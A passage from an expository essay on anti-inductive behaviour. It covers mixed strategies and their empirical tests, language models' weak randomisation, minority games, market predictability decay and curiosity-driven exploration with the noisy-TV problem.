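Real players also have to draw an action from their probabilities, and they see only the action the other player took. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021) studied this case with a fixed learning rate in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*. They proved that the players move away from equilibrium and spend almost all their time close to pure strategies, choosing one action with near certainty. An onlooker who knew the driver's weights would therefore almost always know which road she was about to take. A passenger could not exploit this for long, since each loss would move the driver's weights towards the other road.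 But her preference is about tonight's slip, and on most nights she is easy to predict.

Some newer methods make the current strategies converge as well, a property called last-iterate convergence. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* describes how the regret matching+ method can fail to converge even with three actions per player, and proves that a newer variant always reaches an equilibrium in zero-sum games of this kind. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) names improved versions of gradient descent that also converge. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general method for converting a learning process whose average strategies converge into one whose current strategies do. It applies to a large family of games, including two-player ones.

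### Machines that guess

If people could choose at random, no machine could beat them at matching pennies in the long run. In the 1950s, two researchers at Bell Labs built machines to try to beat people at the game. D. W. Hagelbarger's machine, described in *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, used relays to play against people and other machines. He hoped such research would lead to computers that could adjust to the changing needs of telephone customers.

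Claude Shannon built a simpler version and described it in a 1953 memo. A player moves a lever left or right, and the machine scores a point if it predicted the move. According to LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, it distinguishes eight situations, based on who won each of the last two rounds and whether the player changed sides between them. The machine records what the player does in each situation and predicts that the player will do the same next time. For example, if a player tends to switch after losing twice on the same side, the machine predicts a switch when that situation recurs.

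Shannon remarked that his machine was closer to Edgar Allan Poe's method of play than to John von Neumann's, which is the equilibrium mixture. In Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a schoolboy wins marbles from his classmates by judging how clever each one is and guessing accordingly. The machine can win more than half the rounds against a player with habits, but a player who understood its rule could work out its prediction and beat it.

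In *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020) rebuilt both machines in software and played them against each other. Shannon's simpler machine won, as people had long claimed it would. The researchers' own simple predictor, which used the context of recent moves, beat both machines, whose play was deterministic enough to have patterns.

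### O'Neill's card game

Barry O'Neill designed a cleaner test of whether people play the equilibrium (*Nonmetric test of the minimax theory of two-person zerosum games*, 1987). Each of 25 pairs of people played a card game 105 times. In each round, both players secretly chose an ace, a two, a three or a joker. The first player won if both chose the joker or if they chose different number cards, and the second player won otherwise. The winner of each round received a nickel. In equilibrium, both choose the joker 40 per cent of the time and each number card 20 per cent of the time, and the first player wins 40 per cent of the rounds.

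On average, the subjects came very close to these figures, both in the cards they chose and in how often they won. But individual subjects varied too much to fit them. In one pair, the second player chose the joker 72 per cent of the time. The first player won 83 per cent of the rounds in which he chose the joker and 21 per cent of the others, yet he chose it in only a third of the rounds. If he had chosen it every time and his opponent had not reacted, he would have won about 72 per cent of the rounds instead of 42.

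Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, reanalysed the data and found strong evidence that the subjects' choices depended on earlier rounds. Several subjects responded to their opponents' past moves, which suggests that they did not believe their opponents were choosing at random. Brown and Rosenthal found no sign that play moved towards equilibrium with experience.

### Serves, penalties and pitches

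Perhaps 105 rounds for a nickel each are not enough to teach people to be unpredictable. Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, studied professional tennis players, who have spent their lives practising. They model a serve as a game in which the server chooses a side and the receiver guesses it. In their numerical example, the server's chances of winning the point are as follows.

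| | Receiver guesses left | Receiver guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve to the left | 58% | 79% |
| Serve to the right | 73% | 49% |

In equilibrium the server goes left 53 per cent of the time and the receiver guesses left two thirds of the time. The server then wins 65 per cent of points on each side. So the theory requires equal success on both sides but not equal numbers of serves.

Walker and Wooders collected 3,026 first serves from videotapes of ten matches, nearly all of them finals. Servers won 64 per cent of points after serving left and 65 per cent after serving right. They also tested for a difference in win rates separately for each combination of match, server and side of the court. Only one of these 40 tests showed a significant difference at the 5 per cent level, when chance alone would produce about two. The same tests on O'Neill's 50 subjects gave ten significant differences,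 against the two or three expected by chance.

The tennis players did less well on independence because they switched sides too often, though less so than O'Neill's subjects. People also switch too often when psychologists ask them to produce random sequences. Someone who has served to the left twice feels that a serve to the right is due, and a receiver who knew this could use it to predict the next serve.

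The evidence on equal win rates also has limits. In the study's simulations, when receivers guessed left half the time instead of two thirds, the combined test missed the mistake 42 per cent of the time. A larger study, *Nash at Wimbledon*, used about half a million serves and found that women's first serves fit the theory less closely than men's, though still far better than the play in O'Neill's experiment.

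Penalty kicks in football give the strongest support for the theory. The ball reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper has to pick a side before seeing where it goes. *Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) examined 1,417 kicks taken between 1995 and 2000, mostly in the Spanish, Italian and English leagues. The players passed both tests: their success rates did not differ between sides, and their choices did not depend on earlier kicks. Kickers scored 80 per cent of the time overall, and almost always when the goalkeeper went the wrong way.

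Kickers may find it easier than tennis players do to choose independently of their earlier choices, because more time passes between them. A server makes dozens of choices in an afternoon and can easily remember the last few. A footballer may wait weeks between penalties, so he may be less likely to feel that the other side is due.

Experts playing for high stakes do not always play minimax. Kovash and Levitt, in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, studied more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 plays in American football. Pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too seldom, and both switched too often between their options. Kovash and Levitt roughly estimate that correcting these mistakes could win a baseball team as many as two more games a year and a football team more than half a game a season.

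### Language models

Several studies have found that language models usually aren't well equipped to play a mixed strategy, even though they produce text by sampling words at random.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) tested models on rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek, against an opponent that could query the model and then choose the best reply. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, did better than models with further training to follow instructions and suit their users. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that models were less likely to consider the equilibrium when a version of matching pennies was described as a contest between a startup and a dominant company. They tried to guess what the rival would guess about them, and their choices became erratic.

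*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) separated the decision to randomise from the ability to do it, using a game based on a Chinese story about a horse race. Weaker models mostly played deterministically whatever the prompt. Stronger models randomised more when the prompt stated that randomising was the equilibrium, but stopped when they faced weak opponents. That need not be a mistake, since a player who randomises gives up the chance to exploit an opponent's patterns.

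*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster 2026) reports a more detailed test on six models: Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The game was matching pennies with unequal prizes. The player who wants to match, called Row, chooses Top or Bottom. Matching on Bottom pays Row twice the base prize, and matching on Top pays k times the base prize, where k is 2, 4 or 8. Raising k changes the opponent's equilibrium strategy but not Row's, which is always to play Top half the time. Likewise, when one road was better than the other and the passenger named roads, the driver still took each road half the time, and the passenger changed how often he named each one.

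Instead, with k = 8 and time to reason before answering, the models chose Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies. People make the same mistake. In an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt, 96 per cent of subjects chose Top. In many replies, the models worked out the correct mixture and then gave a reason for choosing one action anyway. In one, Gemma 4 wrote that it should be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

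When k = 2, the models' overall choices were close to half and half only because Foster varied which action came first in the prompt, and the models nearly always chose the first one. Playing as Row, Gemma 4 chose it in all 1,440 replies.

Foster also removed the opponent and told the models what probabilities to use. Without a source of random numbers, none of them reliably matched those probabilities. When the instructions gave the two actions unequal probabilities and the models reasoned first, they almost always chose the more probable action, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so every time.

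In another version, the models made ten choices in a row and could see their earlier choices. When told to choose each action half the time, five of the six models chose the two actions about equally often, but they switched between 80 and 99 per cent of the time, where a fair coin would switch half the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each action, whereas independent coin tosses would produce only about 12 such sequences. An opponent who bet on a switch every time would have been right at least four times out of five against any of these five models. The passenger had similar success once he took the previous evening into account.

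Access to a random number generator almost solved the problem when Foster specified the probabilities. Claude Haiku 5.5's average error fell from 16.8 percentage points to 2.1, about what perfect randomising would produce by chance. But in the game, the models could choose whether to use the generator, and some stopped when the prize for one action rose. Gemma 4 used it in 98 per cent of its decisions at k = 2 but 7 per cent at k = 4 and 8.

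Foster estimated how much an opponent could gain from this predictability by using half of each model's replies to find the opponent's best action and the other half to measure what that action earned. Even with the generator available, an opponent could earn about 4 to 14 per cent more than its equilibrium payoff against Qwen3.8, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Foster found no statistically clear gain against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which used the generator in most of their decisions. The opponent in this calculation did not have to learn during play, and Foster leaves open whether an opponent that had to learn would exploit the models as successfully.

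## Crowds of agents who want to be in the minority

The driver had only one passenger to outguess. If a hundred drivers all want to take the emptier road, each has to guess what the other ninety-nine will do, while the others are doing the same. The drivers only dislike traffic and don't need to care about being predicted, but a forecast of where the traffic will be still changes which road they take.

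### The El Farol bar

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, based a problem on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that offered Irish music on Thursday nights. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go, without consulting each other and knowing only how many people came in past weeks. The evening is pleasant if fewer than 60 come, so a person goes if she expects fewer than 60 and stays home if she expects more.

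Suppose they all trust the same forecast. If it is 40, everyone goes and attendance is 100. If it is 80, everyone stays at home and attendance is 0. The reaction function drops from 100 to 0 as the forecast passes 60, so every forecast above or below 60 is wrong. (At exactly 60, Arthur leaves the choice open.)

The drop is this sharp because everyone has the same limit. Varied limits would smooth it out, as they did for the voters who deserted the mayor. With identical limits, attendance can stay near 60 only if people's forecasts differ. Arthur also argued that people cannot deduce the right forecast. There are many reasonable ways to project past attendance, and which one works depends on which ones other people use.

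He therefore simulated people who reason by induction. He wrote several dozen simple forecasting rules, copied them many times, and gave each of 100 agents a random set of, say, 6, 12 or 23 rules. Suppose attendance in the last five weeks was 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. The rule "same as last week" forecasts 35, "same as five weeks ago" forecasts 76, and "last week's figure mirrored around 50" forecasts 65. Each week, an agent acts on whichever of its rules has been most accurate so far. It then checks all its rules against the new attendance figure, including those it did not use.

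Weekly attendance kept fluctuating, but its average always converged to 60. Regular cycles soon disappeared. If the bar had been full every third week, agents whose rules detected the pattern would have expected a crowd and stayed at home, ending the cycle. On average, 40 per cent of the rules in use forecast more than 60 people and 60 per cent forecast fewer, although the rules on each side kept changing.

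Arthur's explanation is informal. If 70 per cent of the active rules forecast more than 60 for a long time, only 30 people would come. Rules that forecast about 30 would then look accurate, more agents would adopt them, and attendance would rise. This works only if the rules differ enough. If every rule forecast fewer than 60, all 100 agents would come every week. If every agent had the same set of rules, they would all follow the same one, and the bar would be either full or empty.

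A mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each person goes with probability 0.6, would also produce roughly a 60/40 split. But Arthur's agents do not randomise. Once he has assigned their rules, the outcome is determined, and attendance averages 60 because the agents disagree. Each agent expects the rule that has worked best to keep working, so none has anti-inductive beliefs, but any rule stops working once too many agents use it.

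### The minority game

*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997) reduced the bar problem to a simpler contest, now called the minority game. An odd number of players choose between two sides, and those on the less popular side win. For example, the players could be N drivers choosing between roads A and B every evening.

1. Before the first evening, deal each driver S tables at random. A table has one row for every possible sequence of winning roads over the last M evenings, and each row names a road to take.
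2. Each evening, every driver finds the latest sequence in her highest-scoring table and takes the road it names. She tosses a coin if two tables are tied.
3. The road with fewer drivers wins, and each driver on it gains a point.
4. Every table that named the winning road also gains a point, whether or not its owner used it.
5. Add the winning road to the public record, which does not include the number of drivers on each road.

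Here are two tables that a driver might hold when M is 2.

| Winners on the last two evenings | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | B | A |
| A, B | A | B |
| B, A | A | A |
| B, B | B | A |

Suppose the last two winners were A and then B, and the first table leads by 7 points to 6. She follows it and takes A. If B is the emptier road, the second table gains a point and the scores are level. The last two winners are now B and B, for which the tables give different roads, so tomorrow she will toss a coin to choose between them.

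M is the number of past rounds the players remember. There are 2^M possible sequences, so there are 2^(2^M) different tables. This gives 16 tables when M is 2, 256 when it is 3, and more than four billion when it is 5.

On average, half the drivers take each road, but the number can vary widely from evening to evening. With 101 drivers, the best possible result is 50 on one road and 51 on the other, because 50 drivers then win. Larger swings leave the emptier road underused. If only one driver takes road A, for example, she is the only winner, although 49 others could have joined her and won too.

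In Challet and Zhang's runs with 1,001 players, the swings became smaller as memory rose from 6 to 8 to 10, so the players split more evenly between the two sides even though each wanted only its own points. Giving each player more tables generally made results worse. Players switched tables more often, and the new table often did badly as soon as they used it.

Challet and Zhang also periodically replaced the worst player with a copy of the best. When they occasionally gave the copy a new table, the swings shrank over time. When the copies were exact, every player eventually had the same tables and the swings were enormous, so a set of tables that had won in a varied crowd did badly once everyone had it.

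### Better and worse than tossing coins

If each of 101 drivers tossed a coin, the number on road A would have a standard deviation of about 5, and about 46 drivers would win on an average evening. Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, compared the game with this benchmark, giving each player two tables. They found that the size of the swings, relative to the number of players, depends almost entirely on one ratio:

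α = 2^M / N

This is the number of possible histories per player. For 101 players, the results were as follows.

| Memory | Possible histories | α | Swings compared with coin-tossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.08 | Much larger |
| 5 | 32 | 0.32 | Smaller |
| 6 | 64 | 0.63 | Smallest |
| 16 | 65,536 | 649 | About the same |

Savit and colleagues estimated from their simulations that the swings are smallest when α is about 0.5. Yeung and Zhang (2008) report in *Minority Games* that later calculations gave 0.34 for players with two tables, and that the value rises by about 0.5 for each extra table. With five tables each, as in most of Challet and Zhang's runs, the swings would be smallest at an α of about 1.84. For 1,001 players, that corresponds to a memory of about 11, which would explain why the swings were still shrinking at a memory of 10.

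When α is small, many drivers hold tables that agree with one another, so they all change roads together. Savit and colleagues explain this by following a single history, for example "A, B, A". The first time this history occurs, the drivers choose more or less at random and split nearly evenly between the roads. Suppose A wins narrowly. Every table that names A for this history gains a point, and drivers prefer those tables the next time the history occurs. A driver then takes B only if both of her tables name B, which is true of about one driver in four. About 76 of the 101 drivers therefore take A, and the 25 who take B win. The tables that name B now gain a point, which cancels the earlier difference, so the third time the drivers split nearly evenly again.

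In this range, the road that won after a given history usually loses the next time that history occurs, because the drivers reward tables for past success, as an inductive reasoner would. When α is small, the standard deviation is proportional to N, so four times as many drivers produce swings four times as large. If the drivers tossed coins instead, the standard deviation would be proportional to √N, and the swings would only double.

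These crowds produce a pattern that their own players cannot use. In a game with a memory of 4, Savit and colleagues found that each road won half the time after every sequence of four winners, so no player could do better than chance. After sequences of five winners, the chances were unequal, so a player who remembered one more evening could have exploited the difference. Challet and Zhang had already found that when players with memories from 1 to 10 competed together, those with longer memories won more often, although the advantage levelled off at about 6.

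When α is very large, two drivers' tables rarely agree, so their choices are almost independent and the result is close to coin-tossing. At intermediate values, the tables differ enough to keep the drivers from crowding into the same choice, and their responses to the shared record partly offset one another. Some drivers in this range win more than half the time.

The drivers can coordinate without learning real patterns in the traffic. Yeung and Zhang report a finding by Andrea Cavagna that the swings hardly change if all the drivers see the same made-up history instead of the true one. The drivers only need to respond to a common signal and score their tables by the results.

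### Hipsters who switch together

Drivers in the minority game learn which choice won before they choose again. In *The Hipster Effect*, Touboul (2014) studied people who want to differ from the majority but learn late what it is doing. The model has "hipsters", who oppose the trend they see, and "mainstreams", who follow it. Everyone has one of two styles and may switch at any moment. A hipster is more likely to switch when most people seem to share her style.

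Suppose that everyone is a hipster and the two styles are hats and bare heads. If news travels instantly and slightly more than half wear hats, people take their hats off a little more often than they put them on, and the imbalance disappears. If news is delayed, they keep taking their hats off after hats have stopped being the majority style, because they still see the old figures. They learn that bare heads are in the majority only after that majority has grown large, and then they start putting hats on and again continue for too long. As a result, most of them look alike most of the time, even though each is trying to be different.

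In a large population, the process follows an equation for z, which runs from −1 when everyone is bareheaded to 1 when everyone wears a hat. If z′(t) is its rate of change, τ is the delay, and b measures how strongly people react to the trend, then

z′(t) = −2[z(t) + tanh(b × z(t − τ))]

The first term in the brackets pulls the population back towards an even split. The second pushes against the trend as it was a time τ ago (tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the reaction within limits). If b is 1 or less, the even split is stable whatever the delay. If b is larger, it becomes unstable once the delay exceeds

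τ_c = (π − arctan √(b² − 1)) / (2√(b² − 1))

For b = 2, the critical delay is about 0.60, where one unit of time is how long an average person keeps a style when there is no visible trend. Touboul simulated 1,000 hipsters with this value of b. At a delay of 0.5 the styles stayed mixed, and at 0.7 the hipsters switched back and forth together. The critical delay is shorter when people react more strongly, and for b = 4 it is only 0.24. The radio station's forecasts overshot for a similar reason when its listeners reacted too strongly to the last announcement.

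Adding mainstreams weakens the effect, because they cancel out some of the hipsters' reactions. If a fraction q of the population are hipsters, (2q − 1)b replaces b in the formula for the critical delay. If mainstreams are the majority, the delay does not affect whether an even split is stable. When choices are not too random, the mainstreams settle on one style and the hipsters on the other, so the hipsters look alike even with instant news.

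A spread of delays can also keep hipsters from synchronising. Touboul placed the hipsters around a circle, so that news took longer to arrive from people further away. In one set of simulations, they synchronised on a circle of length 1 but not on one of length 0.1 or 3. The delays were too short on the smallest circle, while on the largest, news of a change reached people at such different times that they no longer reacted together.

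Touboul's model shows that a shared wish to differ can produce conformity without any change in what people want. Touboul did not fit the model to any data, so it is not evidence about how actual fashions change. Getting news faster would help these hipsters more than a stronger wish to be different, which would only make the swings start at a shorter delay.

### Traders who only want a profit

Yeung and Zhang describe the minority game as a model of financial markets, with buying and selling as the two sides. The comparison is imperfect, because a trader who buys a share gains if other people buy it after her. While a bubble is growing, buyers can be in the majority and still make money. Savit and colleagues point out that a widespread belief that a price will rise may raise the price for a time, although such bubbles tend to burst. A forecast can therefore be self-fulfilling at first and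 self-defeating later.

Yudkowsky called markets anti-inductive in 2009 to describe their self-defeating side. According to the summary in *Seq Rerun Markets are Anti-Inductive*, if everyone knew that a share always went up, nobody would have a reason to sell it at today's price.

One reader asked whether markets would become inductive again once everybody realised that they were anti-inductive. Another commenter, Liron, said they would not. On Liron's definition, markets are anti-inductive because they reduce the accuracy scores of confident forecasts of future prices. A trader who learns this becomes more cautious about trusting her existing confident forecasts, but she gains no new forecast to act on.

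The claim concerns prices, and the events behind them can still be easy to predict. A further comment on the post illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias that has come up heads nine times in a row. If every possible bias was equally likely at the start, the chance of another head is 10/11. A contract that pays a dollar if the next toss is heads should therefore cost about 91 cents. After another head, the price of a new contract on the following toss would be 11/12 of a dollar, and after a tail it would be 10/12. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is

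10/11 × 11/12 + 1/11 × 10/12 = 10/11

So the price will probably rise by less than a cent, but there is a small chance that it will fall by about eight cents. On average it does not change. A trader can be 91 per cent sure of the toss and still be unable to profit from it. Someone with an anti-inductive belief would expect a rise to make a fall more likely next time, but it does not.

Traders can produce this environment without wanting to defeat a prediction. Suppose that for a year a share has cost 100 pence every Thursday and 102 every Friday. A trader who notices this buys on Thursday and sells on Friday. As others join her, their buying raises Thursday's price and their selling lowers Friday's, until the difference is too small to be worth trading on. They have destroyed the pattern, though all of them would have preferred it to last. If a colleague had predicted that the first trader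 would buy on Thursday, she would have had no reason to prove him wrong while the trade was still profitable, unlike the driver.

### What happens to a pattern after publication

Academic journals provide a test, since they publish patterns in share prices on known dates. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 predictors from 80 studies. Each is a characteristic, such as a company's size or its recent returns, that researchers had found to predict which shares would do better than others. For most of them, McLean and Pontiff calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares that the predictor favoured and selling short the fifth at the other end. (To sell short is to sell borrowed shares, which pays if their price falls.)

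| Period | Average length | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| The original study's data | 323 months | 0.582% |
| After those data end, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% |

After adjusting for differences between the predictors, they estimated that returns fell by 26 per cent after the period covered by the original data and by 58 per cent after publication.

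Splitting the time into these periods helps separate three explanations of why the predictors had worked. Some may have been flukes. Researchers who test 1,000 worthless characteristics at the usual 5 per cent level will find about 50 that seem to work, a problem known as data mining. A fluke should vanish as soon as the original data end, even before publication. Other predictors may pick out risky shares, whose higher returns compensate investors for the risk. Those returns should survive publication, because investors who understand the risk still want that compensation. Others may pick out mispriced shares. Traders who read the study can correct those prices, so the returns should fall after publication.

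McLean and Pontiff treat the first fall, of 26 per cent, as the most that data mining could explain, since some traders probably knew of the research before it appeared. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to traders who learned from the publications. Other changes fit this account. After publication, trading in the relevant shares increased, as did short selling of those the predictor marked as overpriced. Returns on the predictor also began to move more closely with returns on other published predictors, as they would if the same traders were using all of them.

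Trading costs may explain why the returns did not disappear. If a strategy costs 0.25 per cent a month to run, nobody gains by pushing its return below that level. Returns after publication were higher for predictors that required shares that are hard to trade or whose prices often move for company-specific reasons. Returns did not fall for every predictor. Momentum is the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well, and McLean and Pontiff cite a finding by Jegadeesh and Titman that the returns to it rose after the latter pair's 1993 paper on it.

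The estimates depend on which predictors are in the sample. An earlier draft, McLean and Pontiff (2013), covered 82 predictors and reported falls of about 10 and 35 per cent. The 10 per cent fall was too small to distinguish from chance. The gap between the two falls changed less than the falls themselves, from 25 percentage points in the draft to 32 in the final version.

Later work has given data mining a larger role. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* examined the drop in each strategy's return relative to its risk. Each year, the drop for newly published strategies grew by five percentage points, and the year of publication alone explained 30 per cent of the variation. That could mean more money now goes into published strategies, or that researchers now try more characteristics before they find one that works. The other important factors favoured the second explanation. One was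 the number of operations needed to calculate the predictor, since a complicated formula gives a researcher more opportunities to fit chance patterns in the data.

Unpublished predictors that a computer finds by searching past data lose about half their returns after the period those data cover, only slightly more than published predictors lose. Traders may have discovered some of these patterns themselves, but not by reading about them in a journal. Part of the fall that McLean and Pontiff attribute to publication might therefore have happened without it.

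## Agents rewarded for observations they failed to predict

A mystery reader who hopes the murderer will be someone she did not suspect wants her own prediction to fail. After several novels by one author, she may start guessing correctly, which gives her a reason to try another author. AI researchers have given agents a similar preference, usually to make them explore.

### Opposite rewards for the same forecast

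*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes two agents, one rewarded for observations it predicted and the other for observations it failed to predict. Both are idealisations that no computer could run exactly. Each starts with a prior probability for every program that might be producing its observations, and discards any program whose output contradicts an observation.

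The prediction-seeking agent has the utility function

u(h) = 1 if it correctly predicted its latest observation, and 0 otherwise

where h is the history of its actions and observations. It predicts whichever observation it thinks most probable, and it tries to be right as often as possible over a fixed number of future steps.

The knowledge-seeking agent has the utility function

u(h) = −ρ(h)

where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all the programs that fit the history. This is also the probability that the agent originally gave to seeing these observations if it took these actions, so the less probable its history, the higher its utility. It counts only its utility at a single moment some steps ahead, so it will sit through a dull stretch that leads somewhere informative.

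Suppose eight programs are equally probable at the start, when the knowledge-seeking agent's utility is −1. The agent can press a button that makes a lamp flash according to four of the programs and stay dark according to the other four. Either result rules out four programs and raises the agent's utility to −1/2. Another button makes the lamp flash according to all eight programs, so pressing it rules out nothing. The knowledge-seeking agent presses the first button, while the prediction-seeking agent prefers the second because it is sure to predict the lamp correctly.

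Three observations like the first would leave one program and a utility of −1/8. The utility can't rise further, because the true program always fits the history. In general, if the true program has prior probability ρ(q), the agent can halve ρ(h) at most log₂(1/ρ(q)) times. Every wrong prediction at least halves ρ(h), since the observation that occurred was no more probable than the one the agent expected. Ring and Orseau also mention a surprise-seeking agent that receives a reward of 1 for every wrong prediction. With eight equally probable programs, its total reward could be at most 3, because each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining programs.

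### A pattern that stops paying

An agent that learns gradually also uses up its reward. Suppose a panel has a red, a green and a blue light, with one lit at a time. A button marked "next" always changes red to green, green to blue and blue to red, but the agent doesn't know this. For each light, it counts how often each of the three lights has followed, adds one to each count so that none starts with a probability of zero, and uses the proportions as its probabilities.

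If the agent has already pressed "next" n times at a given light, it gives the correct outcome a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 3). Its reward is 1 minus that probability, or 2/(n + 3), which is the bonus from the table of targets with k = 1.

A button marked "shuffle" lights red or green with equal probability, regardless of which light was on before. The agent counts these outcomes in the same way. After n presses of "shuffle", its average reward for the next press is 1/2 + 1/(2(n + 3)).

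| Earlier tries (n) | Reward for "next" | Average reward for "shuffle" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| 99 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Once the agent has tried "next" at every light, pressing that button earns a reward of 0.5 or less, while pressing "shuffle" always earns slightly more than 0.5 on average. So the agent will keep pressing "shuffle" forever. By then it has learned the odds almost perfectly, but knowing the odds of a fair coin doesn't help it predict the next toss.

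### Paying for information instead

The knowledge-seeking agent has the same weakness. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau explained that the agent works only in deterministic environments. In other environments, it may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever. If every possible environment is deterministic, an improbable observation always rules some of them out. But if an environment can include chance, each toss of a fair coin halves ρ(h), so twenty tosses divide it by about a million, even if the agent already knows that the coin is fair and learns nothing from them.

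Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired the agent by rewarding it for what it learns about its environment. In the notation of Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, the reward is the information gain

IG = Ent(w before) − Ent(w after)

Here w is the agent's probabilities for the possible environments, and Ent is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The entropy is 1 bit when two environments are equally probable and 0 once the agent is certain which environment it is in.

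Suppose that an agent thinks "shuffle" is equally likely to be fair or to light red every time. If it presses the button and sees green, it knows that the button is fair and gains one bit. If it sees red, which it expects with probability 3/4, the probability of "always red" rises to 2/3. The entropy falls only to 0.918, so the gain is 0.082. The average gain is

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.082 = 0.311 bits

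An agent that seeks improbable observations would instead count the surprise of each outcome, which is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to that outcome. This comes to 2 bits for green and 0.415 for red, or 0.811 on average. The extra 0.5 is noise that would remain even if the agent knew which hypothesis was true, since a fair button produces one bit of surprise per press and the other kind none. So

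average surprise = average information gain + average noise

After the first green light, each press of the fair button still produces one bit of surprise, but it is all noise. The information gain is zero, so the agent has no reason to press again.

Orseau and colleagues show that their agent does not treat noise as information. It also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, and avoids traps it could never escape.

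Aslanides and colleagues compared the old and new rewards in simulated mazes. One tile in each maze dispensed points with a probability of 75 per cent. The points did not count towards the agents' rewards, but the agents could observe whether they had received any. In one set of runs, the agents knew the maze's layout and were unsure only of the dispenser's location. The agents that sought improbable observations stayed at the dispenser once they found it, because whether it would give points was the only thing they still could not predict. The information-seeking agent had nothing more to learn, so it wandered at random and visited slightly more of the maze.

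When the agents also had to learn the maze's layout, the information-seeking agent explored much more than the others. In one run, it found the dispenser early but kept exploring, and had discovered over 90 per cent of the maze by step 440.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. If the reward is rare, the program may never find it. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an extra reward for "curiosity", equal to the program's error in predicting its next observation. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), noise soon proved to be a problem, and the first solution was to reward only errors that shrink over time.

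Measuring that improvement took a lot of computation, and many later systems went back to rewarding prediction error itself. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this reward in 54 environments, mostly Atari games, without giving the agents their scores. One version still scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games. The researchers suggest that game designers lead players towards new things, so seeking novelty often raises the score. The agents also tended to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

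Burda and colleagues warned that if an event is random, even an agent with a perfect model will earn an average reward equal to the event's entropy. They illustrated this with a maze of nine rooms with a goal in the room furthest from the start. Agents rewarded only at the goal never found it, while agents that also earned a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

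The television also exposed a weakness in inverse dynamics features (IDF), a method designed to ignore anything the agent cannot affect. IDF should ignore an ordinary television, but it does not ignore one that the agent can change with a remote control.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), a companion paper by several of the same researchers, reports this behaviour in *Montezuma's Revenge* without an added television. The agent walked back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so at the doorway the agent could not predict which room it would be in next. Its average final score was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent without any curiosity reward and 4,753 for the average human.

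Their alternative, random network distillation (RND), scored 8,152. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and the agent's reward is its error in predicting that list. The list depends only on the observation, not on chance, so the error falls as the observation becomes familiar. An agent using RND would eventually get little reward from looking at a doorway between two familiar rooms. It could still get reward from watching a television that keeps showing new pictures, because those pictures never become familiar.

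### Methods of 2025 and 2026

Recent methods have returned to rewarding improvement. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) train one network to predict the next observation and another to estimate how large the first network's error would have been before its last update. The agent's reward is this estimate minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, they prove that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

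In one test, an image of a handwritten 0 always led to the same image, while an image of a 1 led to a random image of another digit. The rewards for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. With an older method that subtracts an estimate of the noise, this took about 400 steps, and the two rewards differed until then.

Hou and colleagues also tested exploration with a simulated car in a valley. In the noisy version, the agent could use an extra control that froze the car and displayed random numbers. The table gives the percentage of the car's possible positions and speeds that each method explored.

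| What earns the reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting what the agent can affect (IDF) | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Error in predicting a fixed random network (RND) | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Improvement (Hou and colleagues) | 76.5% | 67.0% |

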